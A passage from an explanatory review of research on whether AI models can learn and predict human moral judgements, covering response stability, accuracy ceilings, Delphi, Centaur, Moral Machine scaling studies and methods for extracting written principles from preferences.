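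A tester can get some evidence by changing the same detail in many different settings. On Ross's view, the detail should always push the verdict the same way, though sometimes too weakly to change it, while on Dancy's view it should sometimes push the other way. Cushman and colleagues' results seem to fit Ross's view better, since each principle had the same direction in all six of its pairs and varied only in strength. But all of those stories were about trading some lives for others. Everyday cases give Dancy's view more support. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but when the friend at the bar lies because he enjoys seeing the woman look foolish, his pleasure makes the lie worse.

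Approximate rules are compatible with either view, since neither Ross nor Dancy expects a short list of instructions to replace judgement.

### Asking the same person again

In most of these experiments, each person answered each question once. If half of the participants say that a traveller may jump the queue, half the population may firmly believe it, or everybody may waver. To find out which is true, researchers have to measure response stability, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

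Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the left and right positions of the patients in those six pairs and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but excluded those who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52.

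Three of the repeated pairs in each study were meant to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair from the second study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years, had no dependants, was obese and could work 40 hours a week. The choices split 53% to 47%.

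For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of each person's answers that matched the patient that person chose more often. In the second study, the average was at least 99% for each easy pair and 86%, 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and its average was 90%. So people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs roughly 10–14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10–18%. Individuals varied from 50%, no better than tossing a coin, to 100%. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

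People's inconsistency does not seem to come from haste. In the second study, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the hard pair described above. They also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. The number of details to compare does not explain the inconsistency alone either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five details, as the controversial pairs did.

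Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life and dependants, then added up the weights to give every patient a score. People changed their minds more often when their scores for the two patients were close. The estimates drew partly on answers to the repeated pairs, so the method itself may have produced part of this link. Still, the link is consistent with someone having quite steady priorities and wavering when those priorities nearly balance. Some participants may have been indifferent and picked either patient.

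The researchers also tested whether the priorities themselves changed. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared its predictions with those of models trained on the same person's other sessions. With one type of model, models of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so contained less error. A better comparison is with an imaginary judge who never deviated from a fixed rule, for whom models of separate sessions agreed 88% of the time. The modest drop from 88% to 80% is evidence that people's priorities shift.

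These findings come from small, mostly American samples of people with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might answer differently. But the result extends beyond kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues compare it with an earlier experiment on sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should cause one death to prevent several. In that experiment, 288 people rated six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other, and about half changed their rating by at least a point.

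A model ought to follow the newer view when someone changes their mind for a good reason, but few of these changes look like that. People who had changed their rating before were more likely to change it again when asked a third time, and those who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as stable as their answers to dilemmas, so the difficulty of the dilemmas probably doesn't fully explain the changes.

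### Asking in a different way

Answers also depend on how researchers put the question, including the order in which they present stories like those about Frank and Dennis. People tend to judge diverting a runaway trolley towards someone more harshly after judging a case of pushing a man off a bridge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that professional philosophers did this too.

People's moral judgements also depend on whether they judge options separately or side by side, which matters when choosing between graded judgements and pairwise comparisons. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, and about allowing the greater damage to happen. When people judged the harmful policy alone, their approval depended partly on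 the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both options side by side, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether the harm was done or allowed. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues later showed in six studies with 719 people that changing the format can reverse which of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma people judge more moral.

So if people rate actions one at a time, they might teach a model that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but if the same people compare actions in pairs, they might teach it to judge actions only by how much harm results. Averaging over more people would not remove this difference, because the format shifts many people's judgements in the same direction. It is unclear which format gets closer to what people really think. Seeing both options may help them notice what matters, or it may draw their attention to whatever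 is easiest to compare.

Changing the procedure does not always change people's judgements. Awad and colleagues asked participants for verdicts on queue-jumping in 25 scenarios. Half thought through who would gain and lose before giving any verdicts, and half did so afterwards. The two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly in any scenario. Experiments that compare separate groups don't show how many individuals would change their own answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested four kinds of framing on the same people.

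### The ceiling on agreement

Response stability limits how well any model can do. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and a model predicts that answer with probability *m*. The chance that the model's prediction matches the person's next answer is

$$mp + (1-m)(1-p)$$

The model's chance of being right is highest when *m* is 1, meaning it always predicts the usual answer, and it is then right with probability *p*. If the person gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, no model that sees only the question can predict single answers to it with more than 86% accuracy. A model that was also given the person's mood that day might do better, but training examples seldom include such information.

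The person does worse than the ideal model. If answers on different days are independent, two of them match when both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one, which has probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For 86%, this is 0.74 + 0.02, or about 76%.

| How often the person gives their usual answer | Best possible prediction of a single answer | Chance that two of the person's answers match |
|---|---|---|
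| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 86% | 86% | 76% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can therefore predict someone's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do, just by leaving out the person's inconsistency. This does not require any understanding that the person lacks.

The 76% applies to a person whose stability is exactly 86%. Boerstler's participants varied widely around that average, and the very stable ones raise the chance of a match more than the unstable ones lower it, so the group average would be nearer 80%. The measured stability is also slightly too high, because chance alone can make one answer more common than the other. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would get the more common side about 59% of the time on average.

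These ceilings assume that the model's predictions can differ from person to person. A model that gives everyone the same verdict has a lower ceiling, because it cannot beat the share of answers that go to the more popular option. On the hard kidney pair above, that share is 53%, whereas a model fitted to each individual could reach 86%. Testing against the majority verdict of several people raises the ceiling. If 70% of people would excuse a lie, the best verdict matches one randomly chosen person 70% of the time and the majority of five randomly chosen people 84% of the time.

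It is hard to know how far a model falls short unless people are asked the same question more than once. Awad and colleagues (2025) report that their best models correctly predicted 79% of individual verdicts on queue-jumping. The experimenters did not ask those participants the same question twice, so the other 21% could reflect the models' mistakes, differences between people that were missing from the models' inputs, or answers that would have changed the next day.

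The ceiling also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. If 80% of a test's questions are like the easy kidney pairs, with 99% stability, and 20% are like the controversial ones, with 86%, the ceiling is about 96%. A model that gets every easy question right and guesses on the hard ones would still score 89%. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard questions carry most of the information about how a person weighs one consideration against another. People's answers to these questions are also the least stable.

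Instability also complicates tests of rule match. A person's verdict on a hard case might change 24% of the time when they are asked again about the same case. If a tester then alters one detail and 24% of verdicts change, that is no evidence that the detail matters. To find out which details affect people's verdicts, researchers need to ask about the original case more than once, but few collections of moral judgements include such repeats.

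## How often do trained models agree with people on new cases?

Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on everyday moral judgements, matched people's verdicts on about 93% of held-out cases. What that figure means depends on what the judgements were, who made them and how the researchers scored the answers.

### What Delphi learned from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled the judgements mainly from four existing collections, as they describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the 2025 version of the study. Nearly 87% of the items come from one of these collections, Social Chemistry. Its crowdworkers read short accounts of everyday situations, taken from sources such as Reddit forums and the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote rules of thumb about them, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Delphi's developers split each rule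 into an action and a judgement, then trained the model to produce the judgement from the action.

Most of Delphi's training examples began as rules that people had written down. These rules are narrow enough to resemble judgements about cases, but Irving and Askell wanted verdicts on cases because people often cannot state the rules they follow. Collecting rules also favours clear cases, since people seldom write a rule of thumb about something they are unsure of.

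The other three collections are skewed in the same way. ETHICS contains short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial and excludes subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers started from a norm and wrote one action that follows it and another that breaks it, so the label records the writer's intention rather than a later judge's opinion. Social Bias Frames contributes offensive and inoffensive online posts, which Delphi's developers rephrased as acts of saying or posting something. They also included about 28,000 pairwise comparisons from a fifth collection but left these out of the main results.

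The judges were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States, so agreement with "people" here means agreement with them.

The number of separate human judgements is also much smaller than 1.7 million. Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million items, or roughly five for each rule. For example, "Change plans if there's a good reason" also appears as a question, and again with a sentence about someone annoyed by a sudden change of plans. Other items reverse a judgement to make a statement Delphi should reject, such as that it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to take. The researchers also varied the grammar so Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike.

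The starting model was T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It had already had extra training on common-sense questions, but leaving that training out lowered the score on everyday situations by only 0.2 percentage points. Training on the judgements took about three days. The finished model answers with a label (good, bad, or "discretionary" for matters of personal choice) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

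### How often Delphi agreed

The researchers got the 92.8% by asking new crowdworkers whether Delphi's phrases were plausible. Three people assessed each phrase, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.2% of the answers about situations and 94.3% of the answers to yes-or-no statements, which average to 92.8%. Lenient assessors, who might find an answer plausible without agreeing with it, do not explain the result. When a program compared Delphi's labels with the original ones, the scores were slightly higher, at 93.5% for situations and 98.0% for statements.

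A smaller version of Delphi's base model reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400. Training it on all of them raised accuracy to 93.2%, which cut the errors roughly in half. But most of the agreement came from pretraining and a small sample of judgements.

This has at least two possible explanations. The base model may have learned most of the common verdicts from general text and needed only 1,400 examples to learn what kind of answer to give. Or the test may contain so many easy items that a model can answer most of it from a few cues, such as the words "stealing" and "helping". In either case, the million or so further judgements contributed less to the high score than the size of the collection suggests.

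The kind of example mattered as well as the number. One training set contained only bare actions, such as "speaking", and another mixed these with actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed set was a seventh of the size, but the model trained on it scored 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for the model trained only on bare actions. This is a reason to collect judgements of detailed cases.

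Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Delphi responds to such details as people do. They wrote 259 new situations by starting with simple actions and adding or changing the context. Delphi labelled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. It labelled driving a friend to the airport as good, but bad if the car is stolen. When added context changed people's judgements, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

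The model's verdicts on these situations were right 88.7% of the time. A verdict can shift in the right direction and still be wrong, for example when a detail moves people from "good" to "bad" but moves the model only from "good" to "discretionary".

This result is better evidence that the model's rules match people's than a score on held-out cases, because it measures how verdicts change with the details. But the researchers chose the details, and many of them, like the stolen car, would change almost anyone's mind. A model that had learned only that stealing, drunkenness and danger make things worse, and that emergencies excuse a lot, would do well on many of these situations. The test also provides less evidence about whether Delphi ignores details that people ignore, which other researchers have examined by rewording scenarios.

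### Easy cases, coarse labels and familiar items

Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. Delphi's 93.5% on situations treats "good" and "discretionary" as one label. With all three labels, Delphi scored 80.4%. The researchers merged the two because the boundary between them is unclear. Eating apples, for instance, is good, but it has so little moral weight that "discretionary" seems right too.

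A useful comparison is with a program that ignores the question and always gives the most common label:

| Type of question | Most common label | Delphi | Share of the gap to 100% that Delphi closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, three labels | 40.6% | 80.4% | 67% |
| Situations, two labels | 66.1% | 93.5% | 81% |
| Yes-or-no statements | 50.0% | 98.0% | 96% |

The statements are the easiest, perhaps because the researchers made half of them by reversing a judgement. A model that has learned that protecting people's feelings is kind only has to detect whether the statement contains "kind" or "rude".

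About two thirds of Delphi's mistakes with three labels were confusions between "good" and "discretionary", which the two-label score doesn't count as mistakes. Some of these confusions are harmless, as with the apples, but others matter. People may admire a lie told to spare a dying person's feelings, or they may think it merely allowed, and a system choosing among several permissible actions needs to know which of them people think better.

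An average can hide poor results on hard cases, as with the kidney patients. Delphi would score 93.5% if it was always right on the clearest 87% of situations and right half the time on the other 13%, though there is no evidence that it did this. Its training and test sets probably contain few hard cases because of how people wrote and selected the judgements.

The agreement rate also counts every mistake equally, however serious. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi sometimes makes errors that people rarely make, and they give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that calls for more reasoning. In a test of 1,000 situations, approving of genocide in that case would lower a model's agreement rate by 0.1 percentage points, the same as calling a loud phone conversation acceptable when most people find it rude.

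The templates could also let a model answer some test items from memory. For example, the training set might include "change plans if there's a good reason" and the test set might include the same words as a question. The size of this effect depends on how often variants of one judgement appeared in both sets. The 259 newly written situations are less open to this problem, and Delphi's accuracy on them was nearly five points lower than its two-label score on the main test. But the added details may also have made those situations harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

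### Equal rights and other cultures

A model that has high agreement with a group of judges can still make errors that the judges would reject, or errors that they share. Delphi's developers tested it for unequal treatment by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, making statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every statement that Delphi rejected as an error, since everyone has these rights.

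Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, but its error rate was much higher for some groups. It rejected about 6% of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and about 3% of those about people from regions such as Africa and the Middle East. It accepted every statement about gender and sexual orientation.

When the statements instead said that people "should have" a right, Delphi rejected only 0.2% of them. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. Another possible explanation is that Delphi treated some of the original statements as claims of fact. Someone might reject a statement that poor people have a right to own property because many of them cannot in practice own much, while believing that they ought to be able to. But even with "should", Delphi rejected some rights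 for homeless people and people from North Korea, which is harder to explain this way.

Delphi correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it wrongly classified eating with your left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. American crowdworkers would probably make the same mistake, so a test based on their judgements would not reveal it. The developers later tried to reduce such biases by adding principles and selected data. Critics have questioned whether anyone should build such a system.

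### Predicting what a particular person will choose

Delphi gives everyone the same verdict, whereas Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a model to predict the choices of individual people. Their data came from psychology experiments rather than moral judgements. They converted 160 experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In some, people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards and try to find out which gives higher rewards.

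Centaur is based on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues kept these fixed and trained added parameters equal to 0.15% of that number. They calculated the error only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than the text of the instructions.

They kept 10% of the participants out of training. For each response, they took the probability that the model had given to what the participant actually did, and calculated the average of the negative logarithm, much as in the Bradley–Terry loss. Converting these averages back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

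| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

These figures are typical probabilities rather than rates of agreement, and one may be low only because there were many possible responses. Comparisons along a row are more informative. Centaur did better than Llama in every row. It also predicted new participants better than the specialised model did in 30 of the 32 tasks for which the researchers had one.

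The later rows cover tests of how far the training carries over. In one familiar task, participants take spaceships to distant planets to look for treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets but keeps the same structure, so Centaur had to recognise the task in a different setting. The experiment with three options is a modest departure from the training, since some of the training experiments had more than three. The researchers left logical reasoning out of the training, and Centaur's advantage over Llama on it was smaller but still clear. They also tested Centaur on several other kinds of experiment not used in training, including one on moral decisions. They report that it predicted people well in all of them, while smaller models and those without the training did so less consistently.

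Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning served as a control for Centaur. None of them predicted people's responses better than the original Llama, so Centaur's improvement came from training on human responses, not from further training in general. That is encouraging for the plan to train models on human judgements, although predicting people's choices does not show that a model has learned what they value.

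Unlike Delphi, Centaur is given everything a participant has done so far in the experiment. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score that the noise in people's answers would allow, and Centaur substantially exceeded it. Their estimate ignored patterns across a person's successive choices, which Centaur could use. When the researchers made it predict each response separately, it reached roughly half the estimated ceiling and did no better than the specialised models. Much of its success in those two experiments therefore came from using each person's recent behaviour. This suggests that a few of a person's earlier value judgements might help a model predict the next one.

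Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about this, including about the assumption that a model which reproduces people's behaviour must work in a similar way. The predictive results above show only that the models agree with people.

### Models without special moral training

Most people now use general chatbots rather than models like Delphi. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with the general models of the time. The best of these was GPT-4, which scored 79.5% without seeing any examples. GPT-4 is from 2023 and several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

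With thirty examples in the prompt, GPT-3's labels were right about 76% of the time, up from 60%. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model much about right and wrong, so they probably helped by showing GPT-3 how the labels work, for instance that "discretionary" applies to eating apples. A low score from a newer general model can therefore mean that it hasn't learned the test's conventions, even if it has learned what people think.

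Recent studies of everyday dilemmas often use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose among the forum's five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to judge. This is a harder test than Delphi's two labels because the model has to assign blame between people and identify posts that lack necessary information.

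The verdicts of general models can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several small open models on 250 of the Reddit posts and 500 situations from Delphi's collection. Adding a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, changed the probabilities of the verdicts on Delphi's situations by 6 to 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the story. An agreement rate for such a model would therefore hold only for a particular prompt. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models with human-like judgements differ from people in the motives they attribute, so the explanations behind similar verdicts may differ.

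The broadest comparison of recent models with people is based on the Moral Machine experiment, in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about which of two groups a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. They ranged from 270 million to a trillion parameters, although the sizes of the commercial models are estimates.

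The dilemmas vary in nine respects, including the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether they are crossing legally. For each of these factors, Takemoto calculated how much it changes the chance of a group being spared, on average. If people spare the younger group 70% of the time and the older group 30%, the effect of age is 40 percentage points, or 0.4. With *m* for the model's nine effects and *h* for the human ones, the distance between them is

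$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}(m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Larger models tended to be closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, and release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto had allowed for size. But almost all the models came out within two years, which is a short time for detecting such a trend.

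Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially if they were small. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters and by about 9% for one with 100 billion. For a small model, then, reasoning helps more than a tenfold increase in size does.

These distances cannot be converted into rates of agreement, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose again that people spare the younger group 70% of the time, which makes their effect of age 0.4. A model that always spares the younger group agrees with the majority every time and with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, but its effect of age is 1.0, which is 0.6 away from the human figure. A model that chooses at random agrees with a randomly chosen person half the time, but its effect of age is zero, which is closer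 to the human figure. Larger models may therefore be closer to people because their priorities are more human, because they are less extreme, or both.

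## Can the unstated rules be recovered from a trained model?

If a model has picked up a rule that nobody wrote down, researchers should be able to find it, put it into words and test it on new people. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths did this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) with judgements from the Moral Machine, the self-driving-car experiment that Takemoto later used with language models.

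Each Moral Machine dilemma shows a car heading towards one group, with another group at risk if it swerves. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, old men, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. These details combine into millions of different dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues kept only those in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, which gave them 15,226,477 judgements.

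### Hand-built rules against a network

They started with simple Bradley–Terry models that give each side a value. One model adds up the value of the lives on each side. Another ignores who the pedestrians are and applies two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines them:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i n_i + \sum_m \lambda_m r_m$$

Here *n* is the number of characters of each kind on that side and *u* is the weight of one such character. For each rule, *r* is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the rule's strength. The researchers chose the form of the model but estimated its 22 weights from people's choices.

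They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 adjustable numbers, giving it the same facts about each dilemma but no instructions for combining them. With little data, the network predicted people's choices worse than the simple models did. More data barely helped the simple models, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook them. All the tests used dilemmas left out of the training data.

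| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Value of lives only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The ceiling in the last row is slightly too high, because the researchers calculated it from the same answers it predicts. The network beat the hybrid by only 1.2 percentage points, but that would be about 180,000 judgements over the whole collection. People's choices must therefore follow some pattern that the hybrid doesn't capture.

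### Why a prediction can be a better guide than the answers

The usual way to find a pattern that a model misses is to list the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. In a very large dataset, that list fills up with flukes. Suppose 70% of all people would save the group on the left in a particular dilemma and the simple model predicts 60%, but 17 of the 20 people who saw the dilemma (85%) saved the left. The model seems to be wrong by 25 points when its real error is 10. If a network trained on many other dilemmas predicts 72%, the gap between the two models is 12 points, much closer to the real error.

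Let *f* be the true share of people who would make a choice, *y* the observed share, *g* the simple model's prediction and *f̂* the network's. If the noise in the observed share has variance σ², the average squared gaps are

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + 2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + E[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

Both gaps contain the simple model's real error, *f* − *g*, plus an unwanted part, which is noise in the comparison with the data and comes from the network's own mistakes in the comparison with the network. If the network's mistakes are unrelated to the simple model's, the middle term is zero, and the network is the better guide once its average squared error is smaller than the noise. More training data reduces the network's error, but the data for any one dilemma stay noisy if only a few people have judged it.

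The network must also be more accurate than the simple model. If both made exactly the same mistakes, there would be no gap between them to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues took it as a sign that they had enough data when the network became more accurate than the simple models. They call the method scientific regret minimisation because it focuses on the errors a modeller should regret, which are errors on judgements that could have been predicted.

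The largest gap between the hybrid model and the data was for a dilemma in which a car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Over 99% of the 649 recorded answers were to kill the people, whereas the hybrid predicted 12% and the network 17%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas of the same type, with equal numbers of people and animals and no crossing signal, in which only 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the people. They concluded that the data for the first dilemma were noisy and were not a reason to correct the model.

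They are probably right about the dilemma, but "noise" as the formula defines it cannot explain the result. If the true share were 17%, chance would usually shift the share among 649 independent answers by only one or two percentage points. A recording fault or someone submitting the same answer hundreds of times seems more likely. The network was useful here because it had learned from similar dilemmas.

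If people made an exception for one unusual combination of details, as Dancy thinks they often should, a network trained on similar cases might smooth the exception away. This seems very unlikely to have happened with the dog and three cats, but the risk remains because the method depends on similar cases usually getting similar verdicts.

### Three patterns and three new experiments

When Agrawal and colleagues compared the hybrid with the network instead, the largest gaps came in dilemmas where a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma, 30% of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the hybrid predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore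 added a rule that people come before animals, regardless of who was crossing legally. The next group of errors suggested a rule favouring the young over the old.

The designers of the Moral Machine had varied both of these contrasts, along with four others, such as male against female and more lives against fewer. Nobody had given the contrasts to the network. Agrawal and colleagues found that adding them improved its predictions when it had little training data but hardly changed them when it had a lot, which suggests that the network could learn the contrasts from the judgements if it had enough of them. This is good evidence that a trained model can contain regularities nobody wrote into it, although these were already in the design of the experiment.

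Later rounds turned up patterns that the designers had not planned. After four rounds, the readable model predicted 76.8% of choices, the same as the network. The researchers then recruited 2,086 people online and tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data.

The first pattern concerned criminals. The rule that people come before animals made the model worse when the person was a criminal, so the researchers had to add an exception. In the new experiment, participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the others, depending on the signal and the car's position. Agrawal and colleagues argue that people exclude criminals from a protection they give to other humans. The experiment confirms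 the lower rate, but a model that gave criminals a low value would also predict it, so the argument for an exclusion depends more on the exception added to the Moral Machine model.

Children who cross illegally produced a subtler effect. Suppose the car is heading towards a girl, with an old woman in the other lane. If an identical adult joins each side, a model that adds up values should make the same prediction as before. Among Moral Machine participants, adding the adults made little difference when the girl was crossing legally. When she was crossing illegally, 66% saved her if she was alone, but only 53% saved her side if she was with an adult. People may excuse a child who doesn't know better, but not an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant, but the supplementary table shows them in the opposite direction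 to the Moral Machine results. Two of the table's columns may have been swapped. Until somebody settles this, the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two.

The last pattern appeared where there was no crossing signal. If people treated this as uncertainty about who was at fault, they should have saved someone at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They did so when the car was heading towards a woman or an athlete, whom participants tended to favour over a man or a large person. But when a man was in the car's path and a woman was in the other lane, participants in the new experiment saved the man only 14% of the time, below the halfway point of 25%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save. All eight of their predictions about this effect held.

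Few people would defend that last pattern as a moral principle, but a model that matches human judgements closely will learn it along with the better ones. The experiments recorded choices, not reasons, so they don't show whether participants could have stated any of these rules. Four rounds of corrections raised the hybrid's accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a model could lack all of these rules and still agree with people almost as often.

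A person had to look through the errors and notice what they had in common. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave this job to a language model. They studied people's choices between imaginary products that four experts had rated. They used Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, to find choices that a simple model should have predicted but didn't. The language model read those cases and rewrote the simple model's code. After five rounds, the best version fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, allowing for the number of adjustable parameters. It gave extra weight to the most reliable expert without ignoring the rest. This doesn't show whether the method works on moral judgements, where the relevant features are harder to list.

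### Turning preferences into written principles

The Moral Machine describes every dilemma with the same few features. Comparisons between chatbot replies have no fixed set of features, so researchers have asked language models to suggest what might matter. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from judgements, the reverse of Anthropic's method, which uses written principles to make judgements.

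Their program gives a language model one pair of replies at a time, with the human choice, and prompts it for principles that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and either picks a reply or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that seldom apply or that disagree with the human choices more often than they agree, and keeps those that best match the human choices.

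Findeis and colleagues tested the principles by giving them to a language model and asking it to judge new pairs. On ordinary preferences this test revealed little, because GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles. The researchers then reversed all the labels, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles, and 66% with principles extracted from 65 other pairs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for extracting the principles and 324 for testing them, it matched 34% without principles and 61% with them. The principles therefore contained some information about the choices, though far from all of it.

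Other methods do about as well. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) drafts criteria for individual pairs and then compresses them into a small core set. *PReMISE* (2026) compared Auto-Rubric, Inverse Constitutional AI and its own method by extracting principles from 1,000 pairs and testing them on 3,000 others. Averaged over four collections, the principles predicted between 63% and 70.5% of held-out choices, depending on the method, the judging model and the instructions, compared with 50% for guessing. People's inconsistency and disagreement must account for some of the errors.

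Some of these correct predictions also come from the model that applies the principles. The judge of the salty soup, for example, preferred the more honest reply unless the other was clearly kinder. A program might extract "prefer the honest reply" and "prefer the kind reply" from that judge's choices. Both would be accurate, but they conflict when the replies are "it's too salty" and "it's an unusual recipe", and the list has no rule for choosing between them. Ross left such conflicts to people's judgement, but here the language model resolves them.

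*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the way principles are combined affects which reply is chosen. In one method, a language model read a list of up to 30 principles and chose a reply. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods chose the same reply only 73% of the time. The language model matched 64.5% of people's held-out choices and the vote matched 60.7%. Rewriting vague principles narrowed that gap to 65.5% against 64.6%, but the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

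The wording of individual principles didn't settle their meaning either. When two different language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of replies, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice. A written list of principles is therefore only part of a rule, and the rest is how the person or model reading the list interprets it.

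### Moral contexts and features inside models

These collections mostly concern what makes a good chatbot reply. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgements directly in *Morality is Contextual*. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including euthanasia, stealing and lying to comfort someone, and asked 101 people whether they would blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. For each kind of action, a program grouped the scenarios by how people's answers divided. A language model then listed details that scenarios in a group had in common, such as explicit consent in some of the euthanasia cases. The program learned how strongly each detail indicated each group and used those weights to predict the most common human verdict.

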